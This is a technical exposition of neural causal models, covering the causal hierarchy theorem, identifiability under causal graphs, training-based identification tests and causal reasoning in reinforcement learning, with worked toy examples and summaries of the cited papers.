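In the sign model, both networks compute U = step(N_AY − 0.5) from their shared noise. The operation ⊕ is a small network, since a ⊕ b = step(step(a + b − 1) − step(a + b − 2) − 1).

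In both models, forcing road 1 is no better or worse than forcing road 0, so the average causal effect of one road relative to the other is zero. But overriding the guide with a rule raises the failure rate by 0.4 in the sign model and leaves it unchanged in the weather model.

More data cannot show which model is right. Each possible record has the same probability under both models, so a log of any length is equally likely under either. A larger network doesn't help, because the two small networks already fit perfectly and extra units only make room for more models that do. One such model applies the sign model to a random half of the trips and the weather model to the rest, which gives an effect of 0.3. Training that penalised complicated networks might consistently pick the weather model, but it would do so even if the sign model were true.

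Recording U separates the two models. In the sign model, trips on road 1 always fail when U = 0 and never fail when U = 1. In the weather model, a tenth of them fail whatever the value of U. If the log shows the first pattern, averaging over the two equally likely values of U gives the correct effect, (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. This calculation assumes that the guide's choice and the outcome have no other hidden common cause. If they might have one, the same problem arises with three recorded variables instead of two.

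Randomising A also works, and doesn't require knowing what the guide can see. If a coin flip picks the road, A no longer depends on U, and the new log shows the effects of interventions directly. Out of 20 trips down road 1, about ten fail in the sign model and about two in the weather model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes a randomised trial as one where the experimenter replaces the function that normally determines the treatment with a source of randomness unrelated to anything else in the system.

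### The neural causal hierarchy theorem

The fork is a typical case. For a given SCM, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues say that a higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with that SCM on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher layer. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that the set of SCMs for which any layer collapses to a lower one has measure zero.

Xia and colleagues use the expressiveness theorem to prove the same for NCMs. Suppose another SCM produces the same observations as the true one but different intervention effects. By the theorem, some NCM matches that SCM at every layer, so it fits the observations perfectly but gives the wrong effects.

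Measure generalises length, area and volume. When variables have finitely many values, a finite list of probabilities, like the six in the diet table, determines an SCM's answers at all three layers. Each list is a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points at which a layer collapses take up no volume in this space, just as a line takes up no area in a square. An SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of corresponding to one of these points, even though they exist.

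In some SCMs, experiments also determine the counterfactuals. For example, if X is a fair coin flip and Y always copies X, any model that agrees with the experiments must have Y copy X in every case. But observations never determine all the intervention effects in a system with at least two variables. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues show this by constructing, for any SCM, a rival that fits the same observations but has different intervention effects. If some variables depend on each other, the rival has no arrows between the variables, and a single hidden cause produces the whole pattern.

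If the variables are all independent, the rival instead contains an effect that never shows in the data. For example, flip two fair coins, each landing 0 or 1, and let X be 1 when they match. Let Y be 1 when the first coin is 1, or when X = 1, the first coin is 0 and the second is 1. The second condition never occurs without intervention, because X is 0 when the coins differ. So X and Y look like two unrelated coin flips in the data. Under do(X = 1), the second condition can occur, and the probability that Y = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

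In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a topological version of the theorem. This avoids the objection to measure-zero arguments that what counts as negligible depends on the measure. They also show that no statistical test could verify that a system is one of the exceptions, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment. An assumption strong enough to derive counterfactuals from experiments in general therefore needs support from outside those data.

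### How far apart the answers can be

The theorem does not say how large the disagreement is, and it can be small. For a single intervention do(X = x), one can work out the range directly. The cases that already had X = x keep their outcomes when someone forces X to be x. For the rest, the records contain no outcome under x, so anywhere from none to all of them could have had outcome y. Therefore

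P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

At the fork, the failure rate under do(A = 1) could be anything from 0.05 to 0.55. In general, the range for do(X = x) narrows as X = x becomes more common in the records, and the effect is known exactly if every case has X = x.

In the diet example, 34/256 of the people in the records have D = 0 and B = 0. The records don't show how many of these people have the rule "always 0" and how many have "same as D", and that rule determines their blood pressure on the other diet. Xia and colleagues construct four NCMs that fit the records perfectly but give different effects for a high-vegetable diet. High blood pressure has a probability of 0.516 in the population as it is.

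| NCM | Probability of high blood pressure under do(D = 1) | Apparent effect of the diet |
|---|---|---|
| Diet affects blood pressure, no shared noise | 0.375 | Beneficial |
| Blood pressure affects diet | 0.516 | None |
| Shared noise, chosen to make the probability as high as possible | 0.648 | Harmful |
| Shared noise, chosen to make the probability as low as possible | 0.211 | Beneficial |

None of the four gives the true value, 0.469. Knowing that diet affects blood pressure and not the reverse would rule out only the second NCM.

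If the data are consistent with a range of effects, an analyst can report the range. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) reviews several neural methods for estimating it. Some train a model to match the observations while maximizing or minimizing the effect. A wide range may not help anyone choose an action, but it shows how much a single estimate would depend on assumptions.

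### Where the argument from universal approximation fails

It is tempting to argue that since neural networks can approximate any function, a network can learn any causal model from enough data. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A large enough network can approximate any function.
2. Networks with noise as an input can therefore represent any causal model.
3. With enough data, training finds networks that reproduce the observations.
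4. Networks that reproduce the observations also give the right intervention effects.

Approximation is not the problem. For functions whose inputs have finitely many values, a network can even be exact.

The claim about representation is also true, by the expressiveness theorem, provided that each variable has its own network. Many generative models lack this structure. A normalising flow, for example, transforms random noise into samples and can reproduce any distribution of data, but it has no separate function for X that one could replace with a constant. One could instead train a separate generative model for every possible intervention, but ten binary variables, each left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, would require 59,049 models. Each model would also need experimental data, unless there were some other way to tie the models together.

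In practice, training always leaves some error, and Xia and colleagues prove nothing about models that fit imperfectly. Even with a perfect fit, the argument fails because its last step is false. The sign model and the weather model both reproduce the log exactly, and at most one of them gives the right effect.

The last step seems plausible because networks succeed at ordinary prediction tasks, such as recognising photographs, where the training examples include the whole input and the correct output. But in the sign model, the outcome Y is a function of A and U, and the log never contains U. A network that received A, U and Y could learn the function easily. Without U, it can correctly learn how often Y equals 1 for each value of A, but nothing more.

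An experiment by Xia and colleagues shows that fitting the observations better does not necessarily improve the estimated effect. In four simulated settings, they trained a generative model on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 observations and used its P(y | x) as an estimate of P(y | do(x)). The model's fit improved with more data in every setting, but it learned the correct average causal effect only in the setting where the two probabilities are equal. The other three failures were expected, because the researchers had adjusted those simulated systems until the correct effect and the observed difference were at least 0.05 apart.

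Causal inference from observations is still possible, and Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues stress that many of the field's main results give conditions under which it works. It requires information from outside the data, such as a causal graph that rules out some of the rival models.

### Finite values, cycles and extensions

The theorems of Xia and colleagues assume that the true SCM has no cycles and that every modelled variable has finitely many values. Ruling out cycles still allows feedback over time, since unfolding a system into time steps removes the loops, as it does for recurrent networks, but it excludes two variables that determine each other within the same step.

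The second assumption excludes quantities such as a robot's joint angles, unless one rounds them to a finite set of values. A variable with a continuous cause has infinitely many possible rules, so a proof that lists them all no longer works. Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Partial Identification Using Neural Causal Models with Continuous Treatment*, extend part of the theory to systems with both continuous and categorical variables. They prove that the range of effects computed with NCMs converges to the correct range as the amount of data grows. Their result depends on the design of the networks and on Lipschitz regularisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with small changes in its input. They give a counterexample in which the method can fail without this regularisation.

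Other work changes what the variables stand for. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) covers systems in which the number of objects varies, such as traffic scenes. It uses one network for each kind of variable, shared across all objects of that kind, and proves an expressiveness theorem for these models. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) studies models whose variables summarise a more detailed system, as a store's stock level summarises thousands of individual items. It proves that the hierarchy theorem still applies, so a summary model that matches the detailed system's observations is almost never guaranteed to match its intervention effects.

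## The constraints under which a neural model gives the true intervention effects

A causal graph can supply information that observations lack. Xia and colleagues build the graph into a neural causal model (NCM) by restricting each network's inputs. They prove that the restricted model gives the true effect of an intervention when the model fits the observations, the graph is correct, and the graph and observations together determine the effect. An analyst can check the fit against data and work out from the graph whether the effect is determined. The graph itself remains an assumption, because observations can rule out some graphs but cannot in general identify the right one.

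### Building the graph into the networks

In a graph-constrained NCM, each variable's network takes as inputs noise and exactly those variables with one-headed arrows into that variable. Two-headed arrows determine which networks share noise. Each maximal set of variables in which a two-headed arrow joins every pair has one noise variable, which feeds every network in the set. A variable with no two-headed arrows forms a set of one, so its noise variable feeds only its own network.

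Xia and colleagues illustrate this by adding sodium intake to the diet example. Let Z be 1 for a high-sodium diet. Eating more vegetables (D) now affects blood pressure (B) only by changing sodium intake, and a hidden factor still affects both diet and blood pressure. The arrows run D → Z → B, with a two-headed arrow between D and B, so the NCM is

D = f_D(N_DB)

Z = f_Z(D, N_Z)

B = f_B(Z, N_DB)

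where each f is a network. Diet is not an input to f_B because the graph has no arrow from D to B. Training changes the weights but never this list of inputs.

The rule about pairs matters when more than two variables share hidden causes. Suppose two-headed arrows join V₁ with V₂ and V₂ with V₃, but not V₁ with V₃. The NCM then has two noise variables, N₁₂ and N₂₃. A single noise variable for all three would let V₁ and V₃ share a hidden cause, which the graph rules out.

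If two-headed arrows join all three pairs of variables, one noise variable feeds all three networks. With no other arrows in the graph, three separate noise variables, one per pair, could not make all three variables copy the same coin flip. To always equal V₂, V₁ could depend only on N₁₂, the noise they share, and to always equal V₃, it could depend only on N₁₃. Since N₁₂ and N₁₃ are independent, V₁ would have to be constant.

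In the store, the order, the profit and the next day's stock form one such set, so N_XYS′ feeds all three networks. Separate noise variables for price swings and bursts of demand are unnecessary because the networks can divide the range of one uniform number into enough pieces to represent every combination of error, demand and price.

### What the theorems guarantee

Xia and colleagues' consistency theorem shows that a graph-constrained NCM satisfies every restriction the graph places on interventions, whatever the NCM's weights. In the sodium example, once someone fixes sodium intake, changing the diet has no further effect on blood pressure. An untrained NCM already has this property because f_B does not take diet as an input, but the sizes of its effects are still arbitrary.

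Even with these restrictions, the representation theorem guarantees that for every SCM with a given graph, some NCM constrained by the same graph gives the same probabilities for all observations and all interventions. Unlike the expressiveness theorem for unrestricted NCMs, it does not guarantee the same counterfactuals.

An effect is identifiable if it takes the same value in every model that fits the observations and has the assumed graph. "Every model" could mean every SCM or only every graph-constrained NCM. In the dual-identification theorem, Xia and colleagues prove that an effect is identifiable in one sense exactly when it is identifiable in the other. If two such SCMs give different values for the effect, then two such NCMs do as well, so an analyst can test identifiability by searching only among NCMs.

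Smaller classes of models do not have this property, and the guide at the fork shows how they mislead. Forcing road 1 makes half the trips fail if the guide follows a sign, and a tenth if only the weather matters. Consider two classes of models that an analyst might fit to this log:

- In models without shared noise, the failure rate under do(A = 1) always equals the recorded rate of 0.1.
- In models of the form Y = A ⊕ I, where I is 1 when the shared noise falls in some interval, the rate is always 0.5. I must equal A ⊕ Y, which is 1 in half the recorded trips, and forcing A = 1 makes the trip fail exactly when I is 0.

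Xia and colleagues use the second class as a warning. Within each class, all the models that fit the log give the same effect, so an analyst who searched only one class would conclude that the effect is identifiable. But the two classes give different effects. NCMs with both an arrow and a two-headed arrow between A and Y include both kinds of model, so a search among them finds this disagreement.

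### Three conditions for simulating an intervention

These theorems imply that replacing the network for X with the constant x gives the true value of P(y | do(x)) if three conditions hold:

1. The NCM reproduces the distribution of the observations.
2. Its inputs and shared noise follow the true causal graph.
3. The effect is identifiable from that graph and the observations.

The proof uses the representation theorem, which implies that some NCM with the true graph both fits the observations and has the true intervention effects. If an effect is identifiable, every NCM that has this graph and fits the observations gives the same value for it, so a trained NCM that meets both conditions gives the true value.

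The trained functions need not resemble the true ones. Xia and colleagues construct an NCM for the sodium example by choosing thresholds that reproduce the records. Its diet variable is 1 when N_DB is at least 0.4375. Sodium intake is high with probability 0.25 on the high-vegetable diet and 0.75 on the other. Blood pressure is high on certain stretches of N_DB, with total length 0.375 when sodium is low and 0.75 when it is high. Setting D to 1 gives

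P(B = 1 | do(D = 1)) = 0.75 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.469

which is the true value, although none of the three functions matches the true SCM's. Without the sodium records, NCMs that fit the data and respect the graph gave answers from 0.211 to 0.648.

Sodium makes the effect of diet on blood pressure identifiable because it splits the effect into two steps that can each be estimated from the records. The effect of diet on sodium can be estimated directly, since no hidden factor directly affects both. The effect of sodium on blood pressure is harder to estimate because the hidden factor affects blood pressure and, through diet, sodium. But diet is in the records, so an analyst can compare people with the same diet and then average over diets. For low sodium this gives 0.536 × 0.4375 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.375, the same as in the NCM. Researchers call this pattern the front-door graph. It requires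 sodium to carry the whole effect of diet, and a direct arrow from D to B would make the effect unidentifiable again.

Whether a reinforcement-learning agent's networks meet the three conditions depends largely on how its training data came about.

### The case without hidden confounding

If the graph has no two-headed arrows, each noise variable feeds a single network and every effect is identifiable. Let W be all the recorded variables that X does not affect. Then

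P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, w) P(w)

with the sum running over all values w. The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) has the same form, but with P(w | x) in place of P(w). The formula thus compares cases with the same background and weights each background by how common it is overall, rather than by how common it is among the cases where X happened to equal x.

Xia and colleagues note that earlier work on SCMs with neural networks mostly assumed this case, in which identifiability is not an issue. The assumption is strong because it requires the analyst to have recorded every common cause of any two variables in the model.

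Even data on every variable can be insufficient if some combinations of values never occur. Suppose the store began to log the operating error E, so that no hidden confounders remained. The manager's rule is X = S ⊕ E, so the manager always orders on an empty morning with an error. The log would therefore contain no such mornings without an order, although errors occur on nine mornings in ten. A network fitted to this log would have to extrapolate for 90% of the cases that a ban on ordering would create. The theorems rule this out by assuming that every combination of values has a positive probability.

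### What a wrongly drawn graph costs

Suppose an analyst draws the graph for the fork with an arrow from A to Y but leaves out the two-headed arrow. Every NCM with this graph that fits the log gives a failure rate of 0.1 under do(A = 1). The effect counts as identifiable, the fit is perfect, and more data only makes the estimate more precise. But if the guide was following a sign, the true rate is 0.5. With the two-headed arrow included, the analyst could conclude only that the rate is between 0.05 and 0.55, which is much less useful but correct.

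A poor fit reveals some mistakes in the graph. If two variables correlate but nothing in the graph could make them correlate, no NCM with that graph can reproduce the data. This check doesn't help with the guide's log, where the road and the outcome are independent, so even a graph with no arrows at all fits perfectly.

Unnecessary arrows are less harmful than missing ones, as long as they do not create a loop. A network can give zero weight to an input or shared noise variable it does not need, so the NCM can still represent the true effects. An extra arrow may make an effect unidentifiable, but any effect that remains identifiable will still be correct. An analyst who is unsure about a hidden confounder should therefore draw the two-headed arrow.

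### Training two models and comparing them

The traditional way to decide whether an effect is identifiable is the do-calculus, Judea Pearl's rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(x) until only observational probabilities remain. Xia and colleagues instead train two NCMs with the same graph on the same data, maximizing the effect in one and minimizing it in the other. If both fit the data and still give the same effect, no other NCM with that graph can fit the data and give a different one, so the effect is identifiable.

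Gradient descent needs functions that change smoothly, so each network outputs the probability that its variable equals 1. At the fork, let p_A(n) be the probability of taking road 1 when the shared noise is n, and let p_Y(a, n) be the probability of failure on road a. Then

P(A = 1, Y = 1) = average over n of p_A(n) × p_Y(1, n)

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = average over n of p_Y(1, n)

Replacing the network for A with a constant removes A's factor from the product. In these experiments, Xia and colleagues estimated such averages from 20,000 random draws of the noise.

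For K records v₁, …, v_K, the two models minimise

Loss (high) = −(1/K) Σ log P(v_k) − λ log P(y | do(x))

Loss (low) = −(1/K) Σ log P(v_k) − λ log [1 − P(y | do(x))]

The first term falls as the model gives the actual records a higher probability, and the second falls as the effect moves in the chosen direction. The weight λ starts at 1 and decreases to 0.001 by the end of training. While λ is large, it pushes the two models toward different effects. If it stayed large, the models would fit the records somewhat less accurately and produce more extreme effects, so even an identifiable effect would appear to have a range.

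With unlimited data and perfect training, the two models give the same effect if and only if the effect is identifiable, and that shared value is the true one. For the failure rate at the fork, their effects would differ by 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5 with the correct graph and by zero without the two-headed arrow. Comparing them cannot show that the graph is wrong, because both models use the same graph.

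In practice, training always leaves some gap between the two models, so the method needs a threshold τ. Xia and colleagues train each pair of models four times on the same data and declare the effect identifiable if the mean gap plus 1.65 standard errors is below τ. They suggest choosing τ from preliminary runs on graphs where the answer is known. In their own preliminary runs, most gaps ended below 0.03 for identifiable effects and above 0.03 for the others. If the data confine a non-identifiable effect to a range narrower than τ, the method will wrongly declare it identifiable. This error is small if both models fit well, because the true effect then lies within that range.

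### Experiments on eight graphs

Xia and colleagues tested the procedure on eight small graphs with binary variables. The effect of X on Y was identifiable in four of them:

- the back-door graph, where the data include the common cause of X and Y;
- the front-door graph from the sodium example;
- the M graph, where P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x);
- the napkin graph, which requires a more complicated formula.

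The effect was not identifiable in the other four graphs. These were the bow, which is the graph of the fork; the instrumental-variable graph, which is the bow plus a recorded variable that affects Y only through X; an extended bow; and a "bad M".

The experiments used 20 random SCMs for each graph, with 10,000 observations drawn from each SCM. The pairs of NCMs were then trained for 3,000 epochs, or passes through the data, with the average causal effect of X on Y as the target. Thresholds of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 were tried.

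In the identifiable settings, the gap shrank slowly towards zero and the share of correct verdicts rose during training. In the others, the gap grew quickly and stayed large, and the verdicts were highly accurate throughout, with perfect accuracy for the bow and instrumental-variable graphs. Stopping training too early is therefore more likely to cause the safer mistake, judging an identifiable effect unidentifiable, than the reverse.

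In a second set of experiments, Xia and colleagues trained a single NCM on each of the four identifiable graphs and measured the error of its estimated effect. The naive generative model, which treats P(y | x) as P(y | do(x)), had succeeded on only one of these, the M graph. The NCM was competitive with weighted empirical risk minimisation, a leading method that weights the records to estimate one chosen effect directly. They used their own version of that method because no public code was available.

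A harder test used a million observations, and each variable other than X and Y was a list of 20 binary values. The NCM's estimates were at least as accurate as the rival method's.

These results support the theory under favourable conditions, since the NCMs always had the correct graph and the graphs were small. Xia and colleagues add that nobody fully understands how errors in fitting the observations carry over to the estimated effects.

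Small errors in a model's fit to the observed data can become larger errors in its estimated intervention effects. Suppose a recorded background variable W equals 1 in half of all cases, and X = 1 in only 1% of those. The combination W = 1, X = 1 then makes up 0.5% of the data, so a model that gets the outcome wrong there loses very little accuracy overall. Under do(X = 1), however, that combination makes up half of the cases, so an error of 0.2 in its outcome probability shifts the estimated effect by 0.1.

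### A version with graph neural networks

An NCM needs a separate network for every variable. Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Relating Graph Neural Networks to Structural Causal Models*, asked whether a graph neural network could do the same job with fewer parts. Such a network takes a graph as part of its input. Each node holds some data, receives a "message" from each of its neighbours and combines the messages into a new value:

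h_i = φ(d_i, combined messages ψ(d_i, d_j) from all neighbours j)

Here d_i is the data at node i, and the same two functions φ and ψ serve the whole graph.

To simulate an intervention on a node, Zečević and colleagues delete the messages it receives from its parents and keep all others. They prove that this produces the same altered graph as an intervention in an SCM. Running the network with those messages deleted is the same as running an ordinary layer on the altered graph.

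They also prove that a suitable choice of φ and ψ can reproduce every function of any SCM. But one shared message function must then contain a different mechanism for every arrow, which makes training very hard. Giving each arrow its own network would solve this and produce a special case of an NCM, but the separate parts are not always easy to interpret. For example, if X = Z ∧ U, the message from Z can be Z itself, which leaves U − (Z ∨ U) as the rest of the function (∧ means "and", ∨ means "or"). The rest still depends on Z, so the message alone does not give the effect of Z on X.

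Zečević and colleagues instead develop a more compact model, the interventional variational graph auto-encoder. One graph network encodes the data as hidden variables, a second decodes them, and both cut the same messages during an intervention. Zečević and colleagues prove that every SCM has a model of this kind that is consistent with it up to the interventional layer. However, their definition of consistency is much weaker than the one for NCMs, because the model only has to agree with the SCM on at least one of its distributions. The proof also relies on data from the interventions in question.

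The experiments likewise used training data from interventions, usually 10,000 samples per intervention. They therefore test how well the model learns effects present in its training data, not whether it can infer them from observational data. On three small graphs, errors in the average causal effect were at most 0.2, out of a possible 2.

The tests also exposed a flaw in the definition. Cutting messages specifies where the intervention happens but not the value it sets. If a variable has no parents, there are no messages to cut, so the network performs the same calculation with and without the intervention. In a standard example about burglar alarms, the model gave the same predictions whether earthquakes occurred at their natural rate or with probability one half.

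A further proof shows that the auto-encoder cannot represent counterfactuals. Answering a counterfactual question requires running two actions on the same noise, but the auto-encoder estimates a separate distribution for each intervention and has no functions to rerun on that noise.

Suppose half of all patients recover on drug 0 and half on drug 1. The same patients may recover on both drugs, or each drug may cure exactly the patients the other does not. The interventional distributions are identical in both cases, but for a patient who recovered on drug 0, the probability of recovery on drug 1 is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The compact graph network cannot determine this probability, but one that reproduced every function of the SCM could.

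### NCMs as explanations of graph networks

*Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models* (Behnam and Wang, 2024) uses NCMs to explain a graph network's predictions. A network may classify a molecule correctly because of a certain ring of atoms, or because of something that merely tends to accompany the ring. The paper's method, CXGNN, tries to find the part of the graph that is responsible. For each node, it builds a causal graph from the node and its neighbourhood, trains an NCM on that causal graph, and computes a score from the NCM's predicted label. The explanation is the neighbourhood of the highest-scoring node.

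They tested it on synthetic graphs that consist of a random base with a small shape attached, where the shape is the correct explanation. This table shows how often each method found exactly the right nodes in 500 test graphs:

| Base and attached shape | CXGNN | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, house | 100% | 100% |
| Random graph, grid | 44% | 43% |
| Random graph, cycle | 67.6% | 49.6% |
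| Tree, house | 99.4% | 3.8% |
| Tree, cycle | 61.2% | 21% |
| Tree, grid | 46% | 33% |

Behnam and Wang report match rates of 67% and 75% on two sets of real molecules, but they used a looser criterion, counting an explanation as a match if all its nodes were correct and it included at least 60% of the true nodes.

These figures measure how well the method finds the right nodes, but they do not show that the NCMs give true intervention effects. The method takes its causal graph from the connections in the input, but a chemical bond between two atoms does not mean that one atom's label causes the other's. The synthetic tests may also be easier than real use because the training loss includes each node's label, which is 1 if the node belongs to the attached shape and 0 otherwise.

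### Certifying agreement by running interventions

If the graph and the observations do not determine an effect, an analyst who can experiment has another option. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, start with all the candidate models that fit the observations and repeat three steps:

1. Find an intervention on which two remaining candidates disagree, by default the cheapest.
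2. Run it on the true system.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted a different result.

The cost of an intervention grows with how far it moves the variables from their observed values. The procedure stops when no intervention below a chosen cost R distinguishes between the remaining candidates. If the true system was one of the initial candidates, every remaining candidate then gives the same effects as the true system for all permitted interventions below that cost, including those that were never run.

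The true model always predicts its own results correctly, so the procedure never discards it. If all the remaining models make the same predictions for interventions that cost at most R, those predictions are therefore correct. Several different models may remain, and their predictions can still differ for interventions that cost more than R.

The two models disagree about a trip that took road 1 at the fork and succeeded. The sign model implies that road 1 was the right one, so the same trip would have failed on road 0. The weather model implies that it would have succeeded there too. Repeating the trip on road 0 would show which prediction is right, but nobody can repeat a journey with the same weather and hidden conditions. The method of Khanzadeh and colleagues holds these conditions fixed across interventions, so it suits a trained network or a simulator, which researchers can rerun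 at will, much better than a patient or a store.

The guarantee requires many interventions in the worst case, and finding the least resource-intensive intervention that separates two models is computationally hard in general. The method also requires the analyst to know which variables directly affect which, and the form of the noise. For continuous variables, the models agree only up to a chosen tolerance.

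The main experiments use networks that classify images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determines whether the label depends on the left or the right digit, and the label is 1 if that digit is 5 or more. In the training images, high digits are close to red and low digits are close to green, so a network could learn to use either shape or colour. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the correct shape-based label 26% of the time.

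The researchers then audited 18 networks designed so that one internal unit represents each digit. The candidates were models over a few coarse variables, such as a digit's size, its colour and the value of its unit. They resemble the summary models of more detailed systems in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024). An intervention could recolour a digit or swap it for another. With R = 0.5, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. Excluding three networks built to violate the assumptions, the candidates included the true description for 96% of the images. Every certificate for those images was correct across 1,728 runs. For the remaining images, where the candidates lacked the true description, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

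Those three networks show how a certificate can fail without warning. In each, a separate pathway decided which digit counted, so the unit for the first digit had no effect on the output. Every candidate model included such an effect. When the permitted interventions included setting that unit directly, the candidates all made the same wrong prediction. The procedure runs only interventions on which candidates disagree, so it did not test this one. With R = 1, 97% of such runs ended with an invalid certificate. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these. Choosing all the interventions at random is far less efficient, but it ruled out the whole set of candidates in 97% of runs because it also tested predictions that they shared.

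## When an agent's training data reveal the effects of interventions

A reinforcement-learning agent intervenes every time it acts, because each action sets a variable. The effects of its actions can therefore be estimated from its own data, without a causal graph or a test for identifiability. The three conditions for simulating an intervention become much easier to meet, but only if the agent's model accounts for everything that influenced the actions in the data. Models trained on records of someone else's decisions often don't meet this requirement, and a model trained on the agent's own records can also fail to meet it if it leaves out something that the policy used.

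### The argument for online learning

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that when an agent learns from its own actions, ordinary conditional probabilities are already interventional ones. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent that learns online collects its own data, so the policy that generates the data and the policy it is learning receive the same observations.
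2. The agent therefore observes every direct cause of its actions.
3. So no hidden variable directly affects both an action and what follows it.
4. Given the observations, an outcome is then as likely after an action as it would be if someone forced that action.

A reward arrives after the action, so it cannot have caused the action. Therefore, only a hidden common cause could make the two probabilities differ.

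The first step still holds when the agent explores. Many agents take a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise follow their current policy. This exploring policy differs from the current one, but both choose actions based on the same observations. The argument also covers off-policy learning from an agent's own stored data, because earlier versions of its policy chose those actions based on the same kind of observation.

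The last step rests on a short proof. The joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor per variable, namely the probability of that variable given its direct causes. The intervention do(A = a) removes the factor for the action, P(a | causes of A). If the observations o include all of those causes, this factor is the same number in every case with observations o and action a, so it cancels when one computes a conditional probability. Hence

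P(y | o, a) = P(y | o, do(a))

As before, the data must contain every combination of o and a, and random exploration ensures that they do.

If a policy has memory, that memory is one of the causes of its actions. Schulte and Poupart therefore condition on the agent's beliefs about the hidden part of the environment as well as on its current observation. When the policy acts on what it remembers, a model that receives only the latest observation does not satisfy the proof's requirement.

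Schulte and Poupart call an agent "transparent to itself". This assumption is safe for a program, because its designer can list every input to the policy, but it is less safe for people. Bareinboim and colleagues cite neuroscience research suggesting that unconscious activity can influence a decision several seconds before the person is aware of deciding. For example, an athlete who learns from experience may be shooting less because of an injury they have not noticed, and the injury may also make their shots worse.

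### When the behaviour policy used more information

Schulte and Poupart use a sports example to show the limit of the argument. A player is healthy or injured, close to the goal or not, and faces a healthy or injured goalie, each with probability one half. The player shoots exactly when healthy and close to the goal, and scores if the goalie is injured. An injured player never scores.

A coach who sees positions but not injuries finds that shots from close range go in half the time. If the coach then orders every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots go in, because half of those shooting are now injured. A player who knows their own health does not make this mistake, because a healthy player close to the goal scores with probability one half whether they chose to shoot or the coach ordered it.

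The coach's error also affects longer plans. Suppose a shot ends the attack and a team that doesn't shoot keeps the ball near the goal half the time. A policy of shooting at random half the time then scores with probability 1/6, but evaluating it with the coach's conditional probabilities gives 1/3.

In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, the later version of their paper, Schulte and Poupart (2025) state the condition as whether the learner could itself carry out the behaviour policy. The coach could not apply the rule "shoot only if healthy", because the coach doesn't know who is healthy. An imitator cannot carry out the policy of a demonstrator who sees more than it does. For example, a self-driving car might learn from drone footage that shows the positions of other cars but not their tail lights. Human drivers brake when the tail light ahead comes on, so the light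 affects both their braking and the risk of an accident.

Learning offline does not by itself prevent an agent from learning the effects of interventions. Schulte and Poupart give the example of AlphaGo, whose training began with records of games between Go masters. Both players see the whole board, and so does a learner with the records. The argument is convincing for a move's effect on the next position, which the rules determine, but less convincing for its effect on who wins. Stronger players choose different moves and also win more often, and the board does not show how strong a player is.

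Even in online learning, conditional probabilities cannot answer questions that use hindsight. Suppose a healthy player passes instead of shooting, and a teammate then scores in a way possible only against an injured goalie. Given that goal, the first player's shot would certainly have gone in, although its chance was one half before the goal. Schulte and Poupart conclude that such questions need a causal model whatever the source of the data.

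### Seeing and doing

Bareinboim and colleagues make the source of the data part of the definition of a learning problem. In their framework, a causal reinforcement learning task consists of how the agent interacts with the environment, what it assumes about the environment's causal structure, which policies it may use, and what reward it seeks. Three familiar kinds of learning differ only in the first two of these:

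| Task | How the agent gets data | Causal assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy learning | Watches another agent act | No hidden confounder of actions and outcomes |
| Online learning | Acts itself | None |
| Causal identification | Watches another agent act | A given causal graph |

"Off-policy" is narrower here than in Schulte and Poupart's usage, where an agent that reuses its own earlier data also learns off-policy.

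Bareinboim and colleagues argue that an agent needs this causal information because the data do not contain it. In the store example, the manager's log and a log from an agent that places its own orders both look like ordinary Markov decision processes. The two logs lead to different transition models and policies, but a reader can't tell from either log whether the manager or the agent placed the orders.

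They also prove that for any environment with the store's causal graph, another environment with the same graph gives the same transitions and rewards in the log but different ones under intervention. For example, the manager's log could equally have come from a store with these functions:

X = S ⊕ E

Y = M

S′ = (S ∧ X) ⊕ D

Here the error E affects only the order, and profit depends only on the swing in prices. Forcing an order on an empty morning has no effect, whereas in the original store it lowers the chance of a full store by 0.64.

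Standard Q-learning fails on the original store's log. The recorded profit averages 0.1 for every combination of stock and order, so the learner gives every action the same value, 1, and cannot rank the rules. Ordering exactly when the store is full would earn 8.2, and ordering exactly when it is empty would earn 1.8. Bareinboim and colleagues say an agent would learn the second rule from the log, but under the store's equations, the value learned for that rule is the same as for the others.

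The two groups largely agree about online learning. Bareinboim and colleagues do not require a graph for it, which fits Schulte and Poupart's conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues see more uses for causal models in other tasks, such as combining logs with experiments, choosing which variables to intervene on, and letting a policy take the decision-maker's intended action as an input.

Intended actions can carry useful information about hidden causes. The manager's intended order equals S ⊕ E, so anyone who knows it and the stock can work out E. Doing the opposite of the intended order makes Y = 1 ⊕ M, which gives a profit on nine days in ten. This rule earns 9, compared with 8.2 for the best rule based on stock alone. To discover this rule by experiment, the store would have to record the manager's intention each morning and sometimes override it.

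### Models that leave out part of the history

Many agents plan with a model that does not predict everything they will observe. Predicting whole images several steps ahead is slow and difficult, and a planner may only need the reward. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) calls such models partial and shows that they can mispredict the effects of the agent's own actions, even when the agent collected all the data itself.

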